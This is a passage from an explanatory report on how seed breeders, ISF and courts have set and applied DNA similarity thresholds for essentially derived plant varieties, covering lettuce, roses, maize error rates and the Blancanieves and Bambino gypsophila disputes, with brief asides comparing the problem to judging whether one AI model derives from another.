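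The International Seed Federation (ISF) planned to review the threshold after five years, in 2009. In October 2013 it still gave 0.96 for all three types (International Seed Federation, 2013), and Reid quoted the same figure in 2014. By 2025 the federation described its thresholds more loosely. *Update on the EDV Concept by the Seed Industry* (Garagancea, 2025) called them a tool for reversing the burden of proof and "not set figures", but still referred breeders to the guidelines for particular crops.

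ISF found too little variation in cotton and, unlike with Iceberg, set no DNA threshold. Under its 2007 approach, a cotton variety is suspect if its traits or genes suggest two or more backcrosses, or if more than 87.5% of its ancestry traces to one variety. This follows the pedigree principle, and 87.5% is the share expected after two backcrosses.

### A gap in roses and a continuum in lettuce

The results for roses were much clearer. The EU-funded project compared 83 rose varieties, including 13 groups that each consisted of an original variety and its mutants. On AFLP markers, each mutant had a similarity score above 0.96 with the variety it came from. No two original varieties reached 0.80, and three-quarters of the pairs that were not mutants of each other scored below 0.50. A second type of marker gave almost the same results. The highest score for an unrelated pair was 0.77, and the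 lowest for a mutant pair was 0.95.

The reason lies in how breeders make new roses. A mutant keeps its parent's genome apart from a few changes. Vosman, Esselink and van Eeuwijk (2003), in *The Use of Microsatellites for Identifying Putative EDV's in Rose*, expected the markers to miss those few changes altogether and the two profiles to be identical except for laboratory errors. An ordinary cross, by contrast, reshuffles two very mixed genomes and produces a plant unlike either parent. Breeders were not filling the space between with backcrosses. Krieger, De Keyser and De Riek (2020), in *Do New Breeding Techniques in Ornamentals and Fruits Lead to Essentially Derived* *Varieties?*, accordingly describe mutants as "totally derived" from one parent and call the line less clear in crops grown from seed. (Krieger works for CIOPORA, whose members would gain from a rule that covers every mutant.)

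The gap is so wide that any threshold from 0.80 to 0.96 sorts the AFLP scores of these 83 roses the same way, and a measurement error of 0.014 can matter only if the threshold is at the very edge of that range. The Greenhouse lettuces have no such gap. A threshold of 0.97 flags eight pairs, 0.96 flags 20, and 0.95 flags at least 37. The scores give no reason to prefer one of these thresholds, so whoever picks one decides how many breeders will have to explain the similarity. Someone setting a threshold for AI models would face the same choice unless the similarity scores of derived and independent models were as far apart as those of roses.

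Where there is a gap, breeders may not need a similarity threshold. Vosman and colleagues proposed borrowing a method from forensic science and estimating the chance that an independently bred rose would have the same DNA profile. They examined 367 hybrid tea roses with two SSR markers and found 31 different profiles on one and 27 on the other. Even for the most common combination, they put the chance of a coincidental match at no more than about 1%, and considered this low enough to shift the burden of proof. That is reasonable for a single accusation against a rose that already looks suspicious. However, an owner who screened several hundred roses could expect a few coincidental matches if the protected variety had a common profile. More markers would fix this, but the method would still not suit lettuce, because sister lines do not have independent histories and ruling out coincidence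 would show only that they are related.

A gap in similarity scores among the varieties on sale can also disappear when breeders use other methods, as Reid's potato study shows. Among about 900 commercial potatoes, only six of some 399,000 pairs scored between 0.85 and 0.95, and the few pairs above 0.95 were known mutants or probable labelling errors. This looks like the pattern in roses. Reid then tested about 1,000 seedlings from five crosses of three related varieties. When he let the variety Ramos fertilise itself, 473 of 17,995 pairs of seedlings scored at least 0.85, and some exceeded 0.95. Crosses between two varieties each produced between nine and 28 pairs scoring at least 0.85. None of the seedlings was a mutant of another. Reid concluded that the right threshold depends on the type of cross, which someone with only two DNA profiles does not know.

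Some ornamental plants are less genetically diverse than roses. In *Implementation of a model for identifying Essentially Derived Varieties*, Borchert, Krueger and Hohe (2008) found very little genetic diversity among 74 varieties and other genotypes of heather, which growers propagate from cuttings.

The barley project tried to make similarity scores interpretable by measuring plants with a known breeding history. Its researchers repeatedly backcrossed one barley family. After one backcross, nearly all comparisons for most plants fell below 0.95, and after two, all comparisons exceeded it. In that family, a threshold of 0.95 would therefore usually allow one backcross but not two. However, the score depends on the formula used. In the slides that accompany their paper, Law and van Eeuwijk list the closest pairs among the 46 commercial barleys by Jaccard similarity, and the highest score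 is 0.92. The 95% figure for those varieties must therefore come from another measure, probably the simple matching coefficient, which the project also calculated.

The amount of backcrossing needed to reach a similarity of 0.95 also depends on how similar the parents are. If two barleys match at 70% of positions, the offspring average 0.925 after one backcross and 0.963 after two. If they match at 90%, the offspring average 0.95 without any backcrossing. Law and van Eeuwijk concluded that breeders should set thresholds crop by crop, and within a crop only for groups of similar varieties. Even then, the same threshold represents different amounts of copying, depending on how closely related the parents were.

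## Thresholds set from known pedigrees: maize (2003 to 2014)

The lettuce threshold came from the most similar pairs of varieties on the market, and nobody knew how many of those pairs were independent. Maize breeders had better evidence for setting thresholds, because public institutes and companies had recorded how they bred many of their inbred lines. A researcher can measure how similar each line is to its known parents and count how often a given threshold classifies the lines correctly. This gives the threshold two error rates: the share of independent lines it wrongly flags (false accusations) and the share of derived lines it fails to flag (missed derivations).

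Setting a threshold requires deciding which lines count as derived, and maize breeders had not agreed on this. Researchers at the University of Hohenheim in Germany tried two conventions. Under the first, a line from an ordinary cross is independent and a line from a single backcross is derived. Under the second, a line counts as derived only after two backcrosses. A regulator testing a cutoff on deliberately modified AI models would also need a convention, for example on how much further training makes a model a derivative.

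### One score, several histories

Heckenberger (2004) reported the main experiment, which commercial breeders had asked for, in a doctoral thesis, *Identification of essentially derived varieties in maize (Zea mays L.)*. Heckenberger, Bohn and Melchinger (2005) published it in a journal as *Identification of essentially derived varieties obtained from biparental crosses of homozygous lines*. The experiment covered 220 inbred lines from two universities and three companies. Among them were 163 triplets, each consisting of a line and its two parents. About 83% of the offspring came from ordinary crosses and the rest from one or two backcrosses.

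The laboratory scored 100 SSR markers and calculated Rogers' distance, which for two fully inbred lines is the share of markers at which they differ. Similarity is one minus that distance.

A line can match one of its parents at a marker for two reasons. It may have inherited the marker from that parent, or it may have inherited it from the other parent at a place where the two parents were already the same. If *p* is the share of the genome that came from the first parent and *s* is the similarity between the parents, then

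expected similarity to the first parent = *p* + (1 − *p*)*s*

A single backcross, where *p* is 0.75 on average, gives an expected similarity of 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.91 if the parents match at 64% of markers. An ordinary cross, where *p* is 0.5, gives the same expected similarity if the parents match at 82%, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.91.

Anyone who has DNA from both parents can work backwards and estimate *p*:

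*p* = (similarity to the first parent − *s*) / (1 − *s*)

The owner of the initial variety usually has only that variety and the suspect line, so in *EDV in Corn*, slides for a UPOV meeting, Bohn, Frisch and colleagues (2007) suggest using the average similarity of unrelated lines in place of *s*. The resulting estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose a breeder makes an ordinary cross between two lines with a similarity of 0.60, and the offspring scores 0.80 against one of them. The true share from that parent is one-half. An owner who assumes that the parents' similarity was 0.40 will calculate (0.80 − 0.40) / 0.60, or two-thirds, and will wrongly suspect a backcross.

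### How often a threshold goes wrong

Even when both parents are available, *p* varies by chance. Heckenberger found shares from 25% to 74% among lines from ordinary crosses, with an average of 49%, and from 51% to 80% among lines from a single backcross. Some lines from ordinary crosses had more of one parent's genome than the average backcross line.

More markers would not remove this overlap. Plants inherit chromosomes in large blocks, so the outcome of a cross depends on a fairly small number of random events. In *Identification of essentially derived varieties with molecular markers*, Heckenberger, Bohn and colleagues (2005) simulated crosses in species with different numbers and lengths of chromosomes. Denser markers narrowed the spread of scores, but only down to a limit set by the number and length of the chromosomes. Species with more and longer chromosomes had less overlap, which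 is one reason a threshold for maize can't simply be reused for another crop.

According to simulations of maize by Bohn and colleagues, a rule that flags any line with more than 64% of one parent's genome would wrongly flag 5% of lines from ordinary crosses and correctly flag 91% of lines from a single backcross. Raising the threshold to 75% would reduce wrong flags to 0.1%, but the rule would then detect only half of the backcrossed lines, because they carry 75% of that parent's genome on average.

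Actual breeding gave worse results than the simulation, which did not include selection. The backcrossed lines in the experiment carried 66% of the repeatedly used parent's genome on average, well short of 75%. Heckenberger attributes this to breeders keeping the most vigorous plants in the backcross generation. Maize plants with more mixed ancestry tend to be more vigorous, so these plants also carried more of the other parent's genome. If the shares follow a bell curve with the spread found in the experiment, the 64% limit would catch about 58% of such lines instead of 91%.

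Heckenberger calculated error rates under the first convention for several thresholds that breeders' associations had already proposed. European breeders work mainly with two types of maize, flint and dent, and develop them as separate gene pools.

| Threshold (SSR similarity) | Flint: ordinary crosses flagged | Flint: single backcrosses missed | Dent: ordinary crosses flagged | Dent: single backcrosses missed |
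|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, from the American Seed Trade Association | 18% | 8% | 7% | 32% |
| 0.80, from ASSINSEL | 3% | 28% | 1% | 61% |
| 0.85, from French breeders | 0% | 64% | 0% | 87% |

The figures for missed backcrosses come from curves fitted to small samples of 21 flint pairs and 20 dent pairs. None of the flint triplets included a backcross, so the 21 flint pairs are lines whose pedigrees imply the same degree of relatedness as a backcross.

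The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common backcrossing is. Suppose competitors breed 100 lines from a protected flint variety, 83 by ordinary crosses and 17 by a single backcross, which is roughly the mix in the experiment as a whole. A threshold of 0.80 would flag about 15 lines, including two or three from ordinary crosses that should not have been flagged. A threshold of 0.75 would flag about 30, half of them wrongly.

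The same threshold is much more lenient to dent breeders, as the table shows. Unrelated dent lines differ slightly more than unrelated flint lines do, so their offspring have lower similarity scores after the same breeding. Lines from crosses between European and US maize were even harder to sort, and at 0.80 the test flagged 7% of their ordinary crosses and missed 81% of their single backcrosses. Heckenberger therefore recommended a separate threshold for each gene pool, set to give the same rate of false accusations. For a 5% rate, the threshold would be 0.79 for flint, which would catch 77% of single backcrosses, and 0.76 for dent, which would catch 63%.

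These error rates assume that the breeding method determines whether a variety is derived, but the treaty's criterion is whether it is predominantly derived. A backcrossed line that ended up with 55% of a protected variety's genome counts as a missed derivation in the table, though a court could reasonably find that it was not predominantly derived. Conversely, a line from an ordinary cross that happened to inherit 74% counts as independent. For some of the errors, the score may reflect what a breeder took from the initial variety better than the breeding method does.

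The laboratory measurements were also imprecise. With 100 SSR markers, a measured similarity of 0.80 had a standard error of about 0.04, so the true value could plausibly lie between 0.72 and 0.88. That range covers the ASSINSEL threshold and both alternatives, except for a few points. Heckenberger called 100 markers the lower limit and proposed testing another 100 in doubtful cases. Doubling the markers would narrow the range only to about 0.74 to 0.86, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of markers.

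The type of marker also changed the error rates. Heckenberger, Muminović and colleagues (2006), in *Identification of essentially derived varieties obtained from biparental crosses of homozygous lines*, tested 104 of the European lines with both AFLP and SSR markers. The two types gave similar average estimates of *p*, 46% and 45% for ordinary crosses and 70% and 67% for single backcrosses. But unrelated lines looked more alike on AFLP markers, which vary less, so a fixed threshold produced quite different error rates with each type. They suggested using both types together.

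Despite these faults, DNA revealed pedigree far better than appearance did. Heckenberger's group grew 58 of the lines and their hybrids at three sites over two years, a larger trial than examiners run for a new variety. With false positives held at 5%, the better of two measures of visible difference detected only 18% of single backcrosses. The group also tested heterosis, a hybrid's extra vigour over the average of its parents, which tends to be smaller when the parents are closely related. Depending on the trait, it detected between 2% and 30%.

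### Green, orange and red zones

While the Hohenheim group worked from triplets, seed companies in France and the United States ran their own projects. SEPROMA, an association of French maize seed companies, measured lines that were already protected in Europe and whose pedigrees were largely unknown. The American Seed Trade Association (ASTA) used US lines with recorded pedigrees and later followed a controlled breeding programme. The maize thresholds drew on all three efforts, so they are based only partly on known pedigrees.

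The French and American associations divided the similarity scale into coloured zones. A pair below 82% on SSR markers was green and raised no suspicion. From 82% up to 90% it was orange, meaning possible derivation, and from 90% it was red. ISF adopted the same two thresholds in May 2007, in guidelines that required at least 150 highly variable SSR markers spread evenly over the chromosomes (reproduced in Le Buanec 2007, *EDV in Corn*).

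ISF wrote that a score of 82% or more would indicate possible derivation "with a low error rate", but didn't give the rate or say which convention it assumed. Heckenberger's results allow a rough estimate, although the marker sets differ. A similarity of 82% falls between two rows of the table, so the results give only ranges or upper limits. For flint maize, an 82% threshold would wrongly flag no more than about 3% of ordinary crosses but miss between 28% and 64% of single backcrosses. For dent maize, it would wrongly flag 1% at most and miss between 61% and 87%. The error rate is therefore low only for wrongly flagged crosses. Keeping those rare is defensible if a flagged competitor must open confidential breeding records, but a breeder who has backcrossed once to a protected dent line will usually not be flagged.

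The red zone is even stricter. At 90%, under the second convention, the test wrongly flagged 7% of flint and 2% of dent lines from a single backcross, and correctly flagged 75% of flint and 16% of dent lines from two backcrosses. A dent line in the red zone is therefore very probably the product of heavy backcrossing, but the test misses most dent lines bred that way.

ISF also chose one pair of thresholds for all maize, although Heckenberger had advised separate ones for each gene pool. A single pair is easier to administer, and breeders do not have to argue about which pool a line belongs to. However, it treats flint and dent breeders unequally, as the table shows.

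### From 82% to 91%

By 2010 laboratories were replacing SSR markers with SNPs, and the thresholds set for SSRs did not suit SNPs. Nelson, Jones and colleagues (2010) compared the two marker types in *Standards for Helping to Determine EDV Status in Maize (Zea mays L.)*. Two lines chosen at random from a group of 26 would differ, on average, at about 65% of the French SSR markers but only 34% of the SNPs. The French SSRs had an average of nearly six versions each, while a SNP usually has two.

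The same comparison showed that two accepted SSR sets could disagree. ASTA had chosen a core set of 150 markers, and SEPROMA had chosen one of 163. For related pairs among the 26 lines, distances on one set explained 80% of the variation in distances on the other. A pair near 82% similarity could therefore be orange on SEPROMA's markers and green on ASTA's.

ASTA and the French association, by then renamed UFS, ran a joint study to translate the thresholds. According to ISF (2014), the researchers used a public set of 50,000 SNPs to test 58 inbred lines representing US and European maize, plus 34 pairs of closely related, company-owned lines. The pairs mattered because disputes arise among closely related lines, and a collection of mostly unrelated lines has few scores near the thresholds.

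The researchers dropped SNPs that performed poorly and those that mainly showed differences between B73 and Mo17, two important founder lines of modern maize. Markers of the second kind would exaggerate the distance between the two lines' descendants. From the remaining 26,800 or so, the researchers selected 3,072 that covered the genome evenly. UPOV's *Identification of SNP Markers to Aid Assessment of Essential Derivation in Maize* (2014), a paper by ISF's experts, gives a standard deviation of 0.004 for this set, compared with 0.031 for the 163 French SSRs.

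When the researchers plotted the SNP distance between each pair of lines against its SSR distance, the slope was about 0.5, as the International Seed Federation had reported in 2013. Halving the distance therefore converts an SSR threshold to its SNP equivalent. The SSR threshold of 82% similarity (a distance of 0.18) becomes 91% (0.09), and the threshold of 90% (0.10) becomes 95% (0.05).

| Zone | SSR similarity | SNP similarity |
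|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 82% | Below 91% |
| Orange | 82% to below 90% | 91% to below 95% |
| Red | 90% or more | 95% or more |

Neither the maize nor the law had changed. Someone who kept the 82% threshold while switching to SNPs would have flagged every pair with an SSR similarity above about 64%, including many produced by ordinary crosses.

Halving the distance is consistent with the earlier formula, in which a line's distance from one parent is (1 − *p*) times the distance between the parents. If SNPs halve the distance between parents, they also halve the line's distance from each parent, so the translated threshold corresponds to the same *p*. This holds on average, but the SSR distances explained 94% of the variation in the SNP distances, so some pairs near a boundary could change zones. Rousselle, Jones and colleagues (2015) published the method in *Study on Essential Derivation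 in Maize* and found that the SNP set still assigned pairs to the same zones with up to 20% of the data missing.

The 82% figure may have been converted from a limit set with RFLP, an older type of marker that SEPROMA started with in the 1990s. UPOV's *EDV in Corn* (2007), which contains SEPROMA's slides, gives a factor of 1.2 for converting RFLP distances into SSR distances. Heckenberger lists an earlier French orange limit of 0.15. If that was an RFLP distance, multiplying by 1.2 gives 0.18, which is 82% similarity. The fit is not perfect, because the same conversion would turn the earlier red limit of 0.10 into 88% similarity, and the red zone starts at 90%.

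Suspicion now begins at 91%, the score that a backcross and an ordinary cross can both produce. The backcross example assumed parents that match at 64%, roughly typical of a European line and a US line on SNPs. The ordinary cross assumed parents that match at 82%. Few unrelated lines are that close, but breeders often cross lines that share ancestors. Heckenberger warned that this makes an accepted breeding method more likely to produce a line that looks derived.

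### What follows from a high score

Under the 2014 guidelines, the burden of proof shifts to the accused breeder once similarity exceeds 91%. A score of 95% is "a strong indication of predominant derivation". Since the burden has already shifted by then, the higher threshold serves only to help arbitrators judge how convincing the breeder's answer needs to be. However high the similarity, predominant derivation is only one of the treaty's three conditions.

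ISF also tells the parties to examine the line's visible characteristics, its breeding records, and its combining ability (how well it performs as a parent of hybrids). The breeding records are the most useful here because they can show whether a 91% score came from a backcross or from an ordinary cross between similar parents. The accused breeder normally holds these records, which is a good reason to put the burden of proof on that breeder.

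The order of these steps had changed by 2008. In the 2007 text, a score of 82% led to an examination of the other evidence, and the burden of proof shifted only "with a sufficient weight of evidence". In the 2008 rule, as the International Seed Federation later quoted it, the threshold was still 82%, but reaching it was now enough to shift the burden, and the other criteria were also to be evaluated. The 2014 text keeps this order and describes the other evidence as "for completeness of information".

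ISF's experts have been less careful about low scores. Their 2014 paper for UPOV labels the green zone "no essential derivation", while the federation's 2013 slides also describe it as "no evidence of predominant derivation". Only the second wording is justified, because so many backcrossed lines fall below the threshold. The difference matters when a DNA test shows 89% similarity but the owner has other evidence of copying, such as a former employee's account.

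Krieger and colleagues report that breeders also consult the zones before any dispute arises, to avoid breeding too close to a competitor's material. A breeder with a marker laboratory can select backcross offspring that score 90% and discard those that score 92%. This partly serves the rule's purpose, since the selected plants contain less of the protected line. But the breeder can also aim for the permitted limit while choosing which valuable traits to keep.

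### The database, the stored lines and the reviews

The maize breeders of the International Seed Federation (ISF) refused to support a central database of the DNA profiles of maize lines in 2007 and again in 2014. It is up to the owner of the initial variety to find out whether someone has derived a line from it. This is difficult in maize because companies sell hybrid seed and keep the inbred parents to themselves. The ISF acknowledged that initial evidence is hard to get, that breeders' pedigree notes are confidential, and that outsiders cannot compare the appearance of a competitor's parental lines. Without a database, companies do not have to disclose profiles of their most valuable lines, and nobody can screen the whole industry's lines for suspiciously similar pairs. It is also hard for anyone outside the companies to check how many existing lines the thresholds would flag.

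The 2007 guidelines said that a gene bank should hold the lines used to set the thresholds, so that breeders could test any new measuring method on them. The joint study reused the lines behind the SSR thresholds to translate those thresholds to SNPs. With only the old scores and no seed or DNA, the researchers could not have measured the same pairs with both types of marker. The 2014 text again advises long-term storage, but it does not name the lines or say who should keep them.

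Both versions of the guidelines call for a review of the thresholds and methods every five years, with the first due in 2012. The joint study began in 2010, but the International Seed Federation (ISF) did not adopt the result until May 2014, seven years after the original guidelines. The study was also narrower than a full review. ISF described it as "essentially a recalibration exercise", and it did not settle whether 82% had been the right threshold for suspecting derivation.

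Further reviews were due in 2019 and 2024, but it is unclear whether either took place. Seed World, a trade magazine, referred readers to the existing maize guidelines in an article from about 2021, and an undated Seed World page still gives the list of 3,072 SNPs as the one the guidelines use. ISF could have reviewed the numbers and kept them without publishing a new document.

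## Courts and registrars test the numbers (2002 to 2013)

By 2007 breeders had agreed on DNA thresholds for lettuce and maize, but the first disputes to reach a ruling concerned plants for which they had set none. At UPOV's 2013 seminar, lawyers and officials described decisions on the cut flowers gypsophila and freesia, a lawn grass and an apple. Judges and officials had to decide for themselves how similar the DNA of two plants must be and how much that similarity should count.

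Few precedents existed. Dutch courts had ruled in three disputes and an Israeli court in one, and Japan had had no lawsuits. Overdijk, who summarized the Dutch rulings in *Essentially Derived Varieties* (2013), had acted as counsel in all three disputes, for plaintiffs in some and defendants in others.

### Blancanieves in The Hague

Gypsophila, or baby's breath, has tiny flowers that florists use to fill out bouquets. The breeding company Danziger owned the rights to a very successful variety, Million Stars. When the Dutch company Astée Flowers began selling a gypsophila called Blancanieves, Danziger wrote to growers that Blancanieves was essentially derived from Million Stars. Danziger said the same of another Astée variety, Summer Snow, although it had no DNA test of that plant.

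Astée, the accused breeder, sued in The Hague to stop the letters. A judge granted a provisional order in 2002, the District Court confirmed it in 2005, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Danziger's appeal in December 2009. Overdijk believed this was the first dispute over an essentially derived variety to reach a court anywhere.

Danziger relied on AFLP tests by Keygene, a Dutch laboratory, which gave Jaccard similarities of 0.944 and 0.937 between Million Stars and Blancanieves. Astée later produced its own AFLP test, which gave 0.822 for the same two varieties using the same formula.

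Chance in the selection of markers probably does not explain so large a gap. If *J* is the score and *n* the number of bands, and each band counts as independent evidence, the standard error is roughly

√(*J*(1 − *J*) / *n*)

Danziger's tests used between 230 and 260 markers. With 245 markers, a score of 0.944 has a standard error of about 0.015, so the true value could plausibly lie between 0.91 and 0.97. If Astée's laboratory used a similar number of markers, the true value for its result could plausibly lie between 0.77 and 0.87. The two ranges do not overlap, although they would be wider if many of the markers were close together on the chromosomes.

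The laboratories' scores could differ because they counted different bands. In an invented example, one laboratory scores only bands that vary among gypsophilas and finds 60 shared and 13 unshared, which gives 60 / 73, or 0.822. Another also counts 159 bands that every gypsophila carries, so its score for the same two plants is 219 / 232, or 0.944, though neither laboratory has made a mistake. The real laboratories may instead have sampled different plants or read faint bands differently.

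The Court of Appeal set out three questions and said that courts should take them in this order:

1. Is the accused variety distinct from the initial variety?
2. Is it predominantly derived from the initial variety, judging by genetic conformity?
3. Does it match the initial variety in the expression of the essential characteristics, leaving aside differences that result from the act of derivation?

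The owner of the initial variety needs a yes to all three. Blancanieves was plainly distinct, so the dispute concerned the other two.

The court would consider any kind of evidence of genetic conformity, but it found AFLP "open to objections". It thought a reliable test needed markers that each come in many versions and together sample the whole genome. AFLP markers have only two states, present and absent. They also tend to cluster on the chromosomes of many plants, and nobody knew how well Keygene's markers covered the gypsophila genome. The court therefore considered 230 to 260 AFLP markers too few.

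The court also objected that a band looks the same whether a plant has one copy of a fragment or several, so AFLP makes plants look more alike than they are. This mattered more than usual because the breeder of Blancanieves had doubled its chromosomes, so it carries up to four copies of a fragment, while an ordinary gypsophila carries up to two. Keygene's reports also gave no standard error and ignored differences in chromosome number among the varieties it had used for comparison.

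Most of these objections are sound, and the missing standard error is the most serious, because without it a judge cannot tell whether 0.944 differs meaningfully from 0.90. The demand for markers with many versions is less convincing. The court doubted that using more AFLP markers would make up for their simplicity, but SNPs are just as simple, and the large set that ISF later adopted for maize was far more precise than the SSRs it replaced.

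Overdijk thought AFLP could still be useful in court because it is quick, fairly cheap and reproducible. In the paper for UPOV's seminar, he listed precautions for anyone who relies on it. Someone other than the party paying for the test should control the plant samples, and the laboratory should not know which varieties it is testing. The laboratory should also check how the markers are spread over the genome, calculate similarity in more than one way and estimate the error.

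### Seventeen visible differences

Danziger would have lost the case even with a flawless DNA test. Examiners at the EU's plant variety office had found that Blancanieves differed from Million Stars in 17 of the 21 characteristics they compared. Nine of these differences concerned the structure of the plant and the shape of its flowers, which largely determine a cut flower's value. The court held that an essentially derived variety may differ from the initial one in only one or a few heritable characteristics, so Blancanieves did not qualify. It saw no need to appoint an independent expert to compare the plants again.

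Danziger had a good argument against counting the 17 differences. Doubling the chromosomes was an act of derivation, and if that one step had caused all or most of the differences, the treaty's third condition would require the court to disregard them. But the court relied on a 1992 UPOV document, which stated that the differences resulting from derivation "should be one or very few". On that reading, the rule does not apply to a breeder whose single step changes many traits.

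The wording came from the draft guidelines that UPOV had postponed in 1993, and it resembled a limit that the 1991 conference had voted down. The court found further support in ISF's arbitration rules, which require a breeder bringing a claim to show that the varieties differ in only one or a few simply inherited characteristics. But those rules bind companies that agree to them, and they do not define the statutory term.

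There is still a case for the court's limit. In *Afgeleide rassen anno 2008*, the Dutch legal scholar van der Kooij (2008) had argued that a breeder who produces a plant very different from the original, by whatever method, deserves some credit and is hardly profiting from another's success. CIOPORA, the association of ornamental and fruit breeders, disagreed. It pointed out that chemical treatments can now change a plant's appearance greatly while leaving its genome almost intact, and argued that all such plants should count as derived. A better DNA test would not settle this disagreement, because it is about whether the owner of the initial variety is entitled to the genome that the other breeder took or to the market for plants that look and perform like the original.

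The DNA evidence also fitted Danziger's theory less well than the high scores suggest. Doubling copies the whole genome, so a plant made from Million Stars by doubling alone should keep almost every band and score close to 1, much as the rose mutants did. Something else, such as laboratory error or an additional breeding step, would have to explain the difference of 5% or 6%.

### Blancanieves in Tel Aviv

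In February 2003 Danziger sued Astée in the Tel Aviv District Court for growing and propagating Blancanieves in Israel. Israel's definition of an essentially derived variety follows the treaty, but its Breeders' Rights Act also has a provision on proof, section 62A. The Israeli lawyer Gabrieli (2013), in *Presentation on Court Decision on Essentially Derived Varieties in Israel*, gives the wording in translation. The accused breeder must prove that a variety is not essentially derived if the owner of the initial variety proves either of two things:

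- "genetic conformity" between the two varieties; or
- that the accused variety keeps the expression of the initial variety's essential characteristics, "except for minor differences".

The section sets no threshold, so the judge decides how much similarity amounts to conformity. DNA evidence alone can shift the burden, however different the plants look, and a close resemblance can shift it without a DNA test.

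The court explained that an owner has to prove the other breeder used the initial variety, but usually has no direct evidence of it. Close similarity makes such use probable, so the section presumes it and leaves the other breeder to "explain the suspicious conformity". As in ISF's maize guidelines, the burden falls on the party that knows where the plant came from. But the section goes further than the court's explanation, because it requires the accused breeder to disprove essential derivation as a whole. That includes showing that the plants differ enough in their essential characteristics, a question on which the breeder has no special knowledge.

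Keygene ran two analyses for Danziger. One found very strong similarity between Blancanieves and Million Stars. The other found that the varieties Astée named as the parents of Blancanieves could not be its parents. Another laboratory confirmed that Blancanieves had four sets of chromosomes and Million Stars two, and a professor from the Hebrew University reported that the plants looked very alike. Astée replied with an AFLP test by the Dutch company IdQ. According to Gabrieli, this test showed no genetic similarity, a much stronger claim than Astée's figure of 0.822 in The Hague would support.

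The original breeder, Mr Van der Kraan, gave an affidavit describing the breeding process, including the use of colchicine, a chemical that doubles chromosomes. Under cross-examination he admitted that at least one of the alleged parents was not a real parent.

Testing a claimed parentage does not require a similarity threshold. Apart from rare mutations and laboratory errors, every band in a seedling must come from one of its parents, so if Blancanieves had several bands that neither alleged parent carried, the account of its origin was wrong. The false account did not prove that Million Stars was the true source, but it left Astée without an explanation when the law required one. A regulator could likewise ask the developer of a suspect AI model for its training records and check them against the model.

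The court accepted AFLP as scientifically recognized and valid, found that Danziger had proved genetic conformity, and shifted the burden of proof to Astée, which could not meet it. The court declared Blancanieves essentially derived, issued a permanent injunction and left damages to a later stage. Under Israeli law, the Breeders' Rights Council may still grant the losing breeder a licence to market its variety if the owner of the initial variety refuses one on reasonable terms.

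### Why the two courts disagreed

| | The Hague Court of Appeal | Tel Aviv District Court |
|---|---|---|
| Who sued | Astée, to stop Danziger's letters | Danziger, for infringement |
| View of AFLP | Open to objections | Scientifically recognized and valid |
| Statute shifting the burden | No | Yes, section 62A |
| Visible differences allowed | One or a few | No such narrow limit |
| Result for Blancanieves | Not essentially derived | Essentially derived |

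The wording of the two definitions does not explain the split. Israel kept the treaty's phrase about retaining the essential characteristics. The Dutch statute of 2005 left it out as a confusing duplication, which should, if anything, have made the Dutch definition easier for Danziger to satisfy.

The two courts also disagreed about AFLP, but that did not decide the Dutch case. Even if the Court of Appeal had accepted a similarity of 0.944, Danziger's claim would still have failed because of the 17 visible differences. Shifting the burden of proof to Astée would not have helped Danziger either, because the EU examiners had already documented those differences.

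The most important cause was how many differences each court allowed. In Tel Aviv, Astée argued that the rule covers only rare and exceptional cases in which a single visible trait has changed, but the court rejected this. If the court had applied the Dutch limit, Astée could probably have met its burden of proof with the EU examination results, even though the breeder's account had been discredited.

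Section 62A and the disproved parentage still mattered a good deal in Tel Aviv. Without the section, Danziger would have had to prove derivation from a disputed similarity score and the failure of Astée's explanation, which might have been enough but would have made the case closer. In The Hague, a more generous view of visible differences would have sent the judges back to the DNA evidence, which they did not trust. Each court had more than one reason for its result, so the two rulings do not settle whether 0.944 is high enough.

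### Bambino and the thresholds of other crops

Danziger also accused another company, Biological Industries, of deriving a small-flowered gypsophila called Bambino from Million Stars. An extended version of the earlier AFLP test gave a similarity of 0.91, lower than the score for Blancanieves. On 7 September 2007, while the Blancanieves appeal was pending, a District Court judge in The Hague provisionally barred the company from propagating and selling Bambino.

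The judge considered 0.90 a good point at which to shift the burden of proof, and supported this by noting that breeders used lower thresholds for other crops. Overdijk gives these as 0.82 for cotton and 0.875 for maize, but apparently swapped them, since van der Kooij and ISF's guidelines both give 0.82 for maize and 0.875 for cotton. In the seminar paper, Overdijk criticized the comparison with other crops, arguing that each crop must be judged on its own characteristics.

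These figures differ between crops, and they also measure different things. The maize threshold applied to SSR markers, while the cotton figure was a share of ancestry. For lettuce, ISF used AFLP markers and Jaccard similarity, as Danziger's laboratory did, with a threshold of 0.96, so a score of 0.91 would not have raised suspicion. The judge could have cleared Bambino or stopped its sale, depending on which crop's figure was used for comparison.

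The order did have a stronger basis. The judge relied partly on the fact that Bambino was much closer to Million Stars than other gypsophilas were, excluding mutants, according to IE-Forum's *Danziger Dan Flower Farm vs. Biological Industries Plant Propagation Ltd. c.s* (2007), a note published on a Dutch legal website on the day of the ruling. This comparison uses one crop and one set of markers, and it reduces the problem of universal bands, which raise the score of every pair.

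The rest of the evidence was weaker. An expert for Danziger suggested that someone might have produced Bambino by irradiating Million Stars. Overdijk considered this irrelevant because it was purely hypothetical. The expert also estimated that radiation would affect 8 of 228 markers, or 3.5%, too few to explain the measured difference of 9%. Biological Industries said it had never used Million Stars, but the judge found this hard to believe given the genetic similarity. The company also listed at least nine visible differences, but the judge considered them small and gave little weight to those in traits that the official examination of gypsophila did not yet cover.

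With 228 markers, a score of 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.02, so Danziger's result was not reliably above 0.90. Biological Industries later commissioned its own AFLP test, which found a difference of at least 13%, or a similarity of at most 0.87. The company appealed, but the parties settled in 2010, after the Blancanieves ruling, so no higher court considered whether the comparison with other crops was valid.

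### A single threshold for ornamental plants

CIOPORA proposed the same number for general use in April 2008. If a reliable DNA test showed a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.90 between two ornamental or fruit varieties, the accused breeder would have to show that the new variety was not predominantly derived. According to van der Kooij, CIOPORA would not treat the score as proof either way, and would let breeders of a crop whose varieties are naturally close agree on a higher threshold. It planned to publish a list of these exceptions each year from April 2009, with details of the tests if breeders wished.

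CIOPORA chose 0.90 on the grounds that it generally separates mutants and similar plants from varieties bred by crossing. This is true of the roses in the EU-funded study, where no AFLP scores fell between 0.80 and 0.96. But van der Kooij found no evidence for other crops in CIOPORA's paper, and no account of how the association reached its decision.

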